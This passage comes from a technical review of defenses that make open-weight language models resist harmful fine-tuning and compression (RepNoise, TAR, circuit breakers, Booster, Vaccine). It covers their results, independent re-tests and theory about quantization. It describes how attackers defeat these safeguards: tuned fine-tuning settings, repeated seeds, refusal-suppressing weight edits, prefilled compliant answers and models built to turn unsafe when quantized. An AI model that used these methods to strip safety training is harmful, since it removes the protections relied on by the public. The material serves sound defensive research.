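| 0.00008, 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

RepNoise is the only defense in the table that holds up beyond the weakest attack. It had the advantage of training on the same examples as the attacker, but that seems to have mattered little. When Rosati and colleagues kept five categories of harm out of the defense's training data and then attacked with them, RepNoise still scored 0.14 or less, against 0.40 to 0.81 for the undefended model. The noise term doesn't work without the ascent term. A model trained without the ascent term scored 0.77 in the weakest attack, worse than the model with no defense.

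General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on MMLU went from 46% to 45%, and the defended model learned five harmless text-generation tasks as well as the original did. However, it fully answered 71% of the safe questions in XSTest that merely sound dangerous, down from 88%.

A model can score low on harmfulness because it produces garbled text rather than refusing. In a wider sweep of learning rates, the attacked RepNoise model did this at 0.00004 and 0.00007, while the attacked undefended model stayed fluent and harmful. Some of RepNoise's protection therefore comes from the model breaking down under attack. That still hinders an attacker, but it would be a fault in a model that someone had only compressed.

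### Whether the defense works at depth

Rosati and colleagues say RepNoise works because it removes harmful information throughout the network's depth, not only near the output. To test this, they froze some of the model's 32 layers during RepNoise training and then attacked the model with 1,000 examples at a learning rate of 0.00006. The harmfulness score was 0.10 both with no layers frozen and with layers 20 to 31 frozen. It rose to 0.56 with layers 10 to 20 frozen and to 0.72 with layers 0 to 10 frozen, about the same as the undefended model's 0.73. The defense therefore depends on changes to the early and middle layers.

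The claim that those changes remove information has less support. With β set to 4, the probe was significantly less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the original. With β at 0.001, the setting behind the main results, the probe's average accuracy was only 0.003 lower, which could be chance (p = 0.065). So the setting that resisted attacks better removed less detectable information, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Probes can be misleading, as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge, and a linear probe may miss what matters. The experiments show that RepNoise changes something important in the early layers, but not what it is.

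### Limits of RepNoise

Stronger fine-tuning defeats RepNoise. One pass over 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 0.0003 raised the score to 0.74, and at 0.00008 two passes were enough to defeat the defense. The result also depends on the random seed, which fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run. At a learning rate of 0.00008, the defense survived three passes with seed 17 but failed after one with seed 7. The main results all use seed 42, and Rosati and colleagues did not average over seeds because the method is so sensitive to them.

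RepNoise also needs training data that resembles the attacker's, so developers would have to guess which kinds of harmful data attackers will use. Fine-tuning on 100 BeaverTails examples left the score at 0.06, but 100 examples from the harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used for testing raised it to 0.74. Training with RepNoise on BeaverTails gave no consistent protection against fine-tuning on toxic text. At the lowest learning rate, the toxicity score reached 0.63, against 0.40 with no defense.

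The result closest to accidental damage is also discouraging. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and, like Qi and colleagues, had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. The undefended model's rating rose from 1.02 to 1.68, and the RepNoise model's rose from 1.16 to 2.13. They count this as a successful defense because 2.13 is still fairly low, but the RepNoise model lost more safety than the undefended one. RepNoise did help when they fine-tuned the models on ten conversations that teach absolute obedience, with the rating rising to 3.4, compared with 4.2 for the undefended model.

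### How tamper-resistant training works

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) present tampering attack resistance (TAR), a training method in which an inner loop simulates fine-tuning attacks and an outer loop updates the model so that the attacks fail. They used it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct both to make refusals harder to remove and to keep the model from regaining dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The second use is a form of unlearning.

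Training goes as follows:

1. Start from a model with a safeguard that need not resist tampering. For refusals, this is the chat model's existing safety training. For dangerous knowledge, a preliminary stage trains the model to map each token of dangerous text to a fixed random vector.
2. Fine-tune the current model on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. At intervals along the way, for example every four steps, compute a tamper-resistance loss on held-out data and its gradient at the attacked weights.
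4. Return to the weights from before the attack. Update them with the accumulated gradients, plus the gradient of a loss that preserves ordinary ability.
5. Repeat from step 2, 750 times for dangerous knowledge and 100 times for refusals.

The overall objective is

minimize over θ: λ_TR × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, and L_retain is the loss that preserves ability. An exact gradient would include how a change in the starting weights alters every later step of the attack. TAR instead treats the attack as adding a fixed displacement to the weights, much as Booster treats its second-derivative factor as a constant. A larger difference is that TAR simulates 64 attack steps and Booster simulates one.

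For refusals, L_TR is the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The simulated attack trains the model on harmful answers, and the DPO loss is low if the attacked model still prefers the refusal. The outer loop therefore searches for starting weights from which that preference survives the attack.

For dangerous knowledge, L_TR is the negative entropy of the attacked model's predictions on dangerous text. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Llama-3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so entropy is highest, at ln(128,256) or about 11.76, when every token is equally likely. Minimizing L_TR therefore pushes the model toward guessing at random on dangerous text, even after the attack.

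Maximizing the attacker's own training loss would be simpler. Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, but the model learned to raise the loss sharply for the first few attack steps, and the loss then fell again. With the entropy loss, the attacker eventually made no progress in any of the 64 steps.

The term that preserves ability is

L_retain = L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²

where x is ordinary text, L_LM is the usual language-model loss, and h gives the model's activations. The second part penalizes activations that move away from those of the starting model, θ₀.

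### TAR's results on dangerous knowledge

Tamirisa and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing gives a score of 25%. They ran up to 26 attacks, mostly 500 steps long, and averaged the results.

| Subject | No defense | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | Accuracy on other subjects, no defense → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
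| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The four other unlearning methods in the comparison did far worse on biosecurity, with accuracy after attack between 61.3% and 66.0%. TAR lowers accuracy on MMLU questions about other subjects by an average of 10.6 points. A lower λ_TR reduces this loss but weakens the defense. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, accuracy on other subjects was 62.5%, and biosecurity accuracy after attack was 39.9%.

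Some attacks failed completely and others largely worked, which the averages don't show. Accuracy ended at 30% or less in 18 of the 26 biosecurity attacks and between 43% and 68% in the other eight. Two of these eight used LoRA and reached 68% and 62%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%. Two others reached 60% and 61% with a learning rate of 0.000002, a tenth of the lowest rate in the biosecurity attacks that TAR simulated in training. These gentler attacks were more effective than most, which suggests that TAR's resistance is specific to the changes it has simulated.

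Earlier versions of TAR were vulnerable to attacks that mixed harmless and harmful training stages. After Tamirisa and colleagues added such an attack to the inner loop, average accuracy under these attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They interpret the drop as a sign that developers can patch specific weaknesses. Nobody put rounding or pruning in the inner loop, so TAR's resistance to them is an open question.

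When TAR's defense holds, the attacked model also loses much of its general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this a problem for the attacker, but it would also affect an innocent user whose data happened to contain some of the restricted material. Fine-tuning on clean data still worked. Two passes over economics texts raised accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% and left biosecurity accuracy at 30.1%.

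### How many steps TAR withstands

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claimed in the abstract of its original 2024 preprint that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of fine-tuning steps. The 2025 conference version changed "thousands" to "hundreds", which matches the tests, since most attacks ran for 500 steps.

The same version describes a bug that had affected the earlier tests. A software library was overriding the random seeds that set the order of the training data, so the test attacks used only data orders that had already appeared in TAR's training. After Tamirisa and colleagues fixed the bug, the attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in five repeated runs, then varied widely between runs up to step 1,000. Other researchers had already found that robustness at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the data.

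Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attack used in training (the inner loop) from 8 to 64 steps, and each increase extended the period in which the attacker made no progress. But training at 64 steps was already computationally demanding, using eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

### TAR's results on refusals

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting dangerous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues ran five fine-tuning attacks, each making ten passes (roughly 170 steps at a batch size of 32) over 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. They then used ready-made jailbreaks to measure the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

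The attacks raised the ordinary model's ASR from 14.7% to 72.5% and TAR's from 31.4% to 63.9%. TAR's rise was 25.3 points smaller, but 16.7 of those points come from its higher ASR before the attacks. After the attacks, its ASR was 8.6 points lower than the ordinary model's. The claim that TAR resists hundreds of steps therefore depends on the knowledge experiments, not on refusals. TAR also scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

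Tamirisa and colleagues ran the same test on a RepNoise version of Llama-2-7B, and its ASR rose from 18.8% to 74.5%. The two models are different, so the comparison is loose, but this result does not look like the near-complete protection that Rosati and colleagues reported. The attack data came from a different source than RepNoise's training data, a condition under which Rosati and colleagues had also found that the defense fails.

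### How circuit breakers work

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) observe in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that a model can still write harmful text once a jailbreak gets past its refusal. Their method changes the activations that arise while the model writes such text, so that the output becomes incoherent partway through. Such a defense should not depend on which jailbreak the attacker uses.

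The main version, representation rerouting, compares a frozen copy of the original model with a copy in training. It uses two losses:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(r_original, r_new)), on harmful text

retain loss = ‖r_original − r_new‖, on ordinary text

Here r_original and r_new are the two models' activations for the same text. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the original activation is (1, 0) and the new one is (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8, and training turns the new one further from the original. Once the new activation reaches (0, 1), the loss is 0, and because of the maximum with zero, turning it past perpendicular doesn't lower the loss any more. The retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were.

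Training begins with nearly all the weight on rerouting and shifts toward the retain loss. At step t of T, the total is

α × (1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α × (t/2T) × retain loss

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, α was 10 and T was 150, so the two loss weights started at 10 and 0 and finished at 5 each. Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained only low-rank adapters in every linear layer from layer 0 to layer 20. They chose adapters because these made training more stable and preserved the model's abilities better than changing its weights directly. The procedure took 20 minutes on one GPU.

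A language model without safety training wrote the harmful requests and answers used as harmful data. Llama-3 would normally refuse such requests, and its activations would then be those of a refusal, so Zou and colleagues deleted the requests and kept only the harmful answers. The ordinary data consisted of harmless conversations and, for Llama-3, extra examples of refusals.

They also tried pushing the harmful activations toward a fixed random vector, as an earlier unlearning method does, but training did not converge. RepNoise and circuit breakers both aim to make the activations on harmful text useless. RepNoise drives them toward random noise at every layer and also raises the loss on harmful answers, while circuit breakers only turn them away from their original direction, at two layers.

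### Circuit breakers' results

The evaluation on HarmBench covered ten conditions, including direct requests with no attack. The table gives the ASR of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for some of them.

| Attack | Ordinary | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Gradient search for a string of tokens to add to the request | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Writing the opening words of a compliant answer for the model | 84.9% | 3.3% |
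| Optimizing the vectors that represent the input tokens | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Adding vectors to the activations that suppress refusal | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten conditions | 38.1% | 3.8% |

On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. Llama-3's MT-Bench score fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00, as did its MMLU accuracy, from 65.6% to 65.0%. The share of harmless user requests it refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

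Protection was weaker for kinds of harm that were missing from the training data. When Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers only on cybercrime, the average success rate of six attacks was 4.4% for cybercrime and 80.1% for misinformation. Training on broader categories carried over better to other kinds of harm.

At least one of the results was too optimistic. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) made a few simple changes to the attack that optimizes input vectors and reached a 100% attack success rate against circuit-breaker models. Zou and colleagues had called this kind of attack unrealistically strong. It is impossible through an ordinary chat interface, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can use it.

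Zou and colleagues did not test any attacks that change the model's weights, and their claims do not cover fine-tuning. The attack most similar to compression adds vectors to the activations, which disturbs them without changing the prompt. However, it pushes them in one chosen direction, while compression disturbs activations throughout the network without targeting refusal.

Tamirisa and colleagues included circuit breakers in their fine-tuning test. The attack success rate of the model with circuit breakers rose from 1.4% to 84.8%, while the ordinary model's rose from 14.7% to 72.5%. The model that was hardest to jailbreak became the least safe of the five they fine-tuned. Resistance to jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to resistance to weight changes, at least when the changes come from harmful training data.

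### Size and spread of the weight changes

If a defense relies on very small changes to the weights, rounding may erase some of them. None of the three papers reports the size of its changes in a form that can be compared directly with a rounding step, and none tests its hardened models after quantization or pruning. They do give some information about where the changes are.

- **RepNoise** seems to change the whole network. Rosati and colleagues measured the distance between the defended model's weights and those of a harmfully fine-tuned model, and it was fairly even across the layers. Without the noise term, the largest differences were in the last layers. Because the comparison was with an attacked model and not the original, the distances mix the effects of the defense and the attack.
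- **TAR** updates the weights directly, without adapters. Its retain loss limits how far activations on ordinary text can move, but nothing in the objective limits how far the weights can.
- **Circuit breakers** leave the last 11 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers unchanged. In the other 21, merging the adapters can alter almost every weight, though only in a low-rank pattern.

The training settings of RepNoise and TAR allow a rough estimate of the largest change either is likely to make to a weight. Both use optimizers from the Adam family, which usually move a weight by no more than about the learning rate in each step. RepNoise takes 1,250 steps at a learning rate that peaks at 0.00002 and averages about half that, so a weight that moved in the same direction at every step would shift by about 0.0125. For TAR's outer loop, the same calculation gives 0.015 for dangerous knowledge (750 × 0.00002)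 and 0.006 for refusals (100 × 0.00006). Most weights presumably move much less, because their gradients change direction during training.

In the earlier example of a layer with weights between −0.3 and 0.3, 4-bit rounding moves a weight by up to 0.02 and 8-bit rounding by up to 0.0012. The hardening changes are therefore probably smaller than the largest 4-bit rounding errors, but many could be larger than the 8-bit ones. The attacks that TAR simulates make even smaller changes, of at most about 0.0026 per weight, because they take 64 steps at a learning rate of 0.00004 or less. TAR trains a model to withstand changes that are much smaller than 4-bit rounding errors but that all push toward harmful text.

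## Independent tests of these defenses against fine-tuning

Other researchers have re-tested these defenses, mostly with stronger attacks, and found much less protection than the developers reported. *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 recent defenses against harmful fine-tuning and concluded that their developers had largely tested them against fixed attacks that ignore how the defense works. A real attacker can change the settings and try again. The re-tests bear on compression only indirectly, but they show how much protection there is to preserve and how much the defenses reduce general ability.

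### Small changes to the test

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested RepNoise and TAR on the models that the developers had released. For TAR, they tested only the version that restricts knowledge of biological weapons, because TAR's developers had reported little benefit for refusals. They mostly used attacks that each defense was supposed to withstand. They note that RepNoise's claims cover only fine-tuning, not other changes to the weights such as pruning.

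The results depended heavily on chance. The code for RepNoise's original tests kept the training data in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, changed nothing else and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range they obtained, but at the two higher learning rates the worst of the five runs left the hardened model almost as harmful as the undefended one. TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks recovered none of the restricted knowledge and that the third reached about 45% accuracy. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, all three exceeded 60% at least once. An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the most successful result, so the defense's worst run is the relevant one for misuse. The average run is more informative for someone who fine-tunes a model once with no harmful intent.

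The attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used standard library, and RepNoise then did no better than the undefended model. A slightly different learning-rate schedule made the attack on TAR succeed consistently. In the runs where TAR had held, the attacker's loss jumped sharply during the first few steps because the gradients were very large, and the new schedule mostly avoided the jump. Qi and colleagues therefore suspect that TAR's effect depends on making the start of fine-tuning unstable. If so, that part of its protection probably wouldn't help against compression, because rounding or deleting weights involves no fine-tuning.

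RepNoise and TAR are supposed to remove harmful information, but much of it seems to remain in the model. An early version of TAR scored close to 25%, the level of guessing, on biosecurity questions in the standard test format. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, accuracy rose above 45% with no change to the weights. A later version fixed this but became overly cautious about harmless biology questions. Fine-tuning that version on the harmless text on which TAR's training was meant to preserve performance also restored much of the restricted knowledge.

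RepNoise also lost much of its effect after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, though ordinary users would not typically choose these examples. One set taught the model a new persona, and the second was picked from Alpaca by other researchers specifically to weaken safety.

### Searching for the strongest attack

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TAMPERBENCH*, a benchmark that searches for the settings that do the most harm to each model. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardened with defenses such as TAR and circuit breakers, and released by the developers of those defenses.

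Each model went through nine attacks:

- Two fine-tune the model on openly harmful data, one by changing all the weights and the other with LoRA.
- One uses harmful data translated into French.
- Three train the model to comply with harmful requests that are framed in a particular way.
- Two fine-tune it on harmless text from books, to represent accidental damage.
- One leaves the weights alone and optimizes the vectors that represent the input.

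Hossain and colleagues used an automated search to test 40 settings for each combination of model and fine-tuning attack. They picked the setting with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that kept at least 90% of the model's original accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options per question. Without this accuracy limit, the most harmful setting for Qwen3-8B reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

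Every model had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74, so none of the five defenses prevented a successful attack. TAR lowered this score the most, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. Contrastive representation learning (CRL), which builds on circuit breakers, lowered it by only 0.01. After malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. The circuit-breaker model refused about as rarely as the undefended one.

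TAR's benefit looks larger by another measure. When Hossain and colleagues scored the same answers with StrongREJECT's smaller, specially trained judge, TAR averaged 0.41 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. This average includes the attacks TAR resists, whereas the worst-case score reflects only the attack it resists least. TAR seems to make attacks harder, but not hard enough to stop someone who can try several.

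Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves, including Booster, T-Vaccine and TAR but not Vaccine or RepNoise, to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster's average score after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on Llama-3-8B or Qwen3-8B.

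Faulty re-implementation probably doesn't explain these failures. Hossain and colleagues tested their version of T-Vaccine in the original paper's setting, Llama-2-7B with 10% harmful data, and got a harmful score of 7%, lower than the 15% the paper reported. In a similar check, their version of Booster cut the StrongREJECT score from 0.18 to 0.03. Both defenses worked against weaker attacks on an older model but failed against a wider search for attacks on newer models.

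### Loss of ability

Some hardened models lose much of their general ability before anyone attacks them. In the benchmark, the TAR model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Guessing would score 10%. Part of the drop came from formatting, since 22% of the TAR model's responses didn't give an answer letter as the prompt required. But when a language model graded the responses by their content, accuracy rose only to 24%, so most of the drop was a real loss of ability.

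T-Vaccine did even more damage to the two Llama models, cutting their accuracy from 38–46% to 7–9%, no better than guessing. Hossain and colleagues found that the T-Vaccine version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct often copied an example from the prompt, stopped before answering or gave wrong answers. Without examples in the prompt, it also refused too often. The T-Vaccine paper measured ordinary ability only after fine-tuning on a task, which would not have revealed this damage.

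Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, also found a large loss of accuracy with TAR. They trained their own version on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of the original 64. Its MMLU accuracy was 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model. It refused 2.4% of harmless requests, up from 0.1%.

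These losses complicate any test of compression, because a hardened model's low StrongREJECT score may partly reflect lost ability. The benchmark's limit on capability loss doesn't correct for this, because it is relative to each model's starting point. A TAR model that starts at 18% accuracy can fall to about 16% and still be within the limit. People who compress models to run on small machines would also have little reason to choose one that had already lost more than half its accuracy.

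### Milder attacks

Because several defenses were designed for weaker attacks, Hossain and colleagues added a milder test with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. At the benchmark's batch size of 16, the longest run includes about 1,000 examples, of which about 20 are harmful. They searched for the best settings for Booster and for a simplified version of TAR that simulates one attack step instead of 64. Then they repeated the search for attack settings against the resulting models.

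Tuning Booster cut its StrongREJECT score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Tuning the simplified TAR cut its score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also usually reduced the loss of ability; on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Booster's loss of MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 14 points to 8. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version still scored 0.82 or more on StrongREJECT.

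It isn't clear from the description whether the starting scores are for undefended models or for the same defenses with default settings. If they are for the defenses with default settings, the improvement shows the effect of tuning those settings, and the gain over an undefended model could be larger or smaller. The difference between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B also makes it hard to predict how well Booster would work on another model.

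Results under the weak attack may be a better guide to compression than results under the strong one. A strong attacker tries dozens of settings and keeps whichever does the most harm. Someone compressing a model usually rounds its weights once, without searching for the rounding that best removes refusals. A defense that fails against the strong attack could therefore still help with compression if it keeps refusals stable when the weights change modestly. Qi and colleagues similarly argue that safeguards that fail against determined attackers may still be useful if they make accidental damage from fine-tuning on ordinary data less likely.

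The benchmark offers some support for separating the two kinds of protection. After fine-tuning on harmless book text, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.35, while the CRL version scored 0.26. After malicious attacks, both scored 0.85. CRL's advantage appeared only with harmless data, and the scores do not show how much of it existed before fine-tuning. The harmless-data scores are not typical of accidental damage, because the search looked for the settings that weakened safety most.

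Applying findings about mild fine-tuning to compression is still an inference. Booster and TAR train against small steps toward harmful answers. Rounding weights to 4 bits isn't optimized to produce harmful answers, but it can move individual weights much further, so a defense could withstand mild fine-tuning and still fail after rounding.

Hossain and colleagues define tampering as changing a model's weights or internal representations, which is broad enough to include compression. However, none of the nine attacks is quantization or pruning, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence on whether hardened models stay safe after either. Researchers can add attacks to its software, and adding quantization or pruning would allow a direct comparison with the same models, prompts and judge. *TamperTest* (2026), another benchmark, measures a model's behavior throughout fine-tuning instead of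 only before and after. This could show whether a defense holds during the small changes early in a run, even if it fails later.

### Changes that involve no training

Models that resist harmful fine-tuning may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Kuo and colleagues tested such models with two simple attacks that involve no training. One edits the weights to suppress a pattern in the activations associated with refusal, and the other supplies the beginning of a compliant answer for the model to continue. They focused on two defenses, TAR and SEAM. SEAM is designed so that harmful fine-tuning also ruins the model's general abilities. Across several models and sets of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

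TAR resisted the weight edit much better than SEAM or the undefended model on one benchmark, so some of its protection carried over. But this TAR model had lost about 20 points on MMLU, which may explain part of the difference.

Kuo and colleagues also compared five defenses, including RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All five lowered the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning, with TAR lowering it the most, by 26 points, but all five remained vulnerable to the weight edit. Training a model against simulated versions of that edit lowered the edit's success rate by 34 points but gave no protection against fine-tuning. Combining this training with TAR helped against both. In these tests, models mostly resisted the kind of change they were trained against, which is a reason to doubt that defenses against fine-tuning will automatically protect against rounding or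 pruning.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same weakness in three other models, one of which had a self-destructive safeguard similar to SEAM. Manipulating the prompt or the internal representations made the models give harmful responses substantially more often. None of the three had been hardened with Vaccine, Booster, RepNoise, TAR or circuit breakers, so the result supports the general pattern but adds no evidence about those methods.

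Compression, like the weight edit, changes a model without training it, but it doesn't target refusal. A hardened model that fails against the edit could therefore still refuse harmful requests after ordinary 4-bit rounding.

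## Theoretical arguments for and against robustness carrying over to compression

Rounding, pruning and fine-tuning all change a model's released weights, so a model trained to tolerate one of these changes might tolerate the others. Whether it does depends largely on how far each change moves the weights and in which direction.

### The flatness argument

Let L(w) be the loss on safe answers to harmful requests, which is low when the model refuses reliably. Suppose training has produced weights w for which

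L(w + δ) ≤ c for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. Quantization replaces w with nearby weights w′. If the distance from w to w′ is at most r, the inequality covers that change too, and L(w′) ≤ c. The same holds for pruning. A model that is flat in this sense stays safe after any compression of that size, whatever the algorithm.

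The conclusion follows if the training guards against changes to the weights, the compression error is no longer than r, and the training found the worst change within r. Any objection must therefore dispute one of these conditions.

Some evidence suggests that flat models compress better, though it concerns accuracy, not safety. *Train Flat, Then Compress* (Na, Mehta and Strubell, 2022) compares BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned with ordinary training and with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), the method that Vaccine resembles. After 90% of the weights were pruned, accuracy at detecting duplicate questions fell from 89.1% to 83.0% with ordinary training and from 89.2% to 85.4% with SAM. The models were retrained after each round of pruning, so this result doesn't isolate tolerance to a single sudden change. The paper also reports an advantage for SAM after 8-bit quantization, which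 involved no retraining.

The guarantee can't explain this advantage, because SAM used a radius of 0.05, while rounding BERT's roughly 110 million weights to 8 bits moves them a distance of about 7, if they span the same range as in the earlier rounding example. SAM must have made the models flatter well beyond the radius it trained on. This is the best theoretical reason for optimism about the hardening methods, which might also give protection beyond the changes they simulate.

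A second experiment links tolerance of random changes to tolerance of fine-tuning. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights while adding random noise to the weights at every step. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, its loss on the kind of text used in its original training rose from 2.97 to 3.37, while a normally trained model's loss rose from 2.94 to 3.49. The model was very small and had no safety training, but the result is what we would expect from the flatness argument when fine-tuning is harmless.

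### How the defenses meet the conditions

**Vaccine and T-Vaccine** protect the loss on safe answers, which is the one that matters here, but they perturb activations. Rounding the weights also shifts each layer's output, so their training is relevant if that shift is small enough. With a 4-bit step of 0.04, the typical rounding error is 0.04/√12, or about 0.0115 per weight. For a matrix with 4,096 outputs, the shift is then about 0.0115 × √4,096 = 0.74 times the length of the input. If the input to each of 32 layers had length 1, the combined shift for a single token would be about 4.2 with 4 bits and 0.25 with 8 bits. Vaccine used a perturbation size ρ of 2 in one of its tests, which is less than the 4-bit shift. Real inputs are probably longer than 1, so even 8-bit rounding may exceed what Vaccine simulates.

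*Booster* changes the weights but limits how fast the loss on harmful answers falls. *Antibody* (2026) also aims to make this loss flat. A loss that is both flat and high could protect against rounding, because harmful answers would stay improbable after any small change to the weights. However, *Booster* leaves the loss much lower than ordinary safety training does, so flatness would keep harmful answers fairly probable.

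TAR simulates changes to the weights, and its refusal version then measures whether the model still prefers to refuse. However, TAR samples a set of fine-tuning attacks instead of searching all weight changes within some distance.

**RepNoise and circuit breakers** simulate no weight changes, so the flatness argument gives no reason to expect protection from either.

None of these methods finds the true worst case. Vaccine and Booster estimate it from a single gradient, which is accurate only for changes small enough that the loss is nearly linear. Enlarging the simulated change to match 4-bit rounding would make the estimate inaccurate and would probably also make the model less capable, as a large ρ did in Vaccine.

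### The size of compression errors

Rounding with a step of 0.04 produces errors spread fairly evenly between −0.02 and 0.02. Over d weights, they add up to a distance of

step × √(d / 12)

For 7 billion weights, this is 0.04 × √(7,000,000,000 / 12), or about 966. With 8 bits and a step of 0.00235, it is about 57. The simulated and actual fine-tuning changes are far smaller:

| Change | Distance |
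|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding, 7 billion weights | 966 |
| 8-bit rounding, 7 billion weights | 57 |
| TAR's simulated attack, upper limit for 8 billion weights | 229 |
| Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca | 3.14 |
| Booster's simulated step | 0.1 |
| Short harmful fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B | 0.071 |

Chen and colleagues measured the two Qwen distances. The TAR figure assumes that every weight moves by the earlier upper limit of 0.0026, which doesn't happen in real training. If the harmful Qwen run took ten steps, the number Chen and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper, it covered about 8% of its equivalent upper limit, and 8% of TAR's limit is about 19. Booster's developers trained adapters, so Booster's step may correspond to a somewhat different distance in the full weights.

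The estimated distance of 966 is probably too high for a real model. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, its coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 with noise of 0.003 per weight and to zero with 0.006. Rounding errors of 0.0115 should therefore ruin the model, but GPTQ and AWQ produce usable 4-bit models. Practical quantizers usually give each small group of weights its own range, which reduces the spacing between rounding levels. A spacing of 0.01 gives a distance of 242, which is still more than 2,000 times the step that Booster simulates.

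On size alone, then, none of the defenses simulates anything close to 4-bit rounding, except perhaps TAR at its implausible upper limit.

### Direction

A longer move does not necessarily do more damage. Consider an invented loss landscape with one million directions, in which one direction has a curvature of 100 and the others have a curvature of 0.001. Moving a distance x along a direction with curvature k raises the loss by ½kx². The worst move of length 1 goes entirely along the steep direction and raises the loss by 50. A random move of length 1 spreads itself over all the directions, so its average effect depends on the average curvature:

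½ × (100 + 999,999 × 0.001) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.00055

A random move would have to be about 300 times longer to do as much damage as the worst one.

Harmful fine-tuning follows the gradient of harmful data, so it moves the weights in directions that weaken refusal. Ordinary rounding depends on where each weight lies between two levels, which has little to do with refusal. Compression therefore changes the weights more than harmful fine-tuning does, but the change is mostly undirected. However, a publisher can deliberately prepare a model that behaves safely at full precision and becomes unsafe only when someone quantizes it, as *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) describes.

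The same landscape makes it possible to compare two ways of hardening a model:

| Change to the landscape | Loss rise, worst move | Loss rise, random move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.00055 |
| Steep direction reduced from 100 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.00050 |
| All other directions reduced from 0.001 to 0.0001 | 50 | 0.00010 |

Flattening the steep direction makes the worst move 100 times less harmful but reduces the damage from a random move by only 9%. A defense against fine-tuning could therefore work very well and barely reduce the damage from compression. The last row shows that the reverse is also possible. Real models have many steep directions and their loss is not a simple quadratic, so the numbers only illustrate that a model can have one kind of robustness without the other.

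### The safety basin

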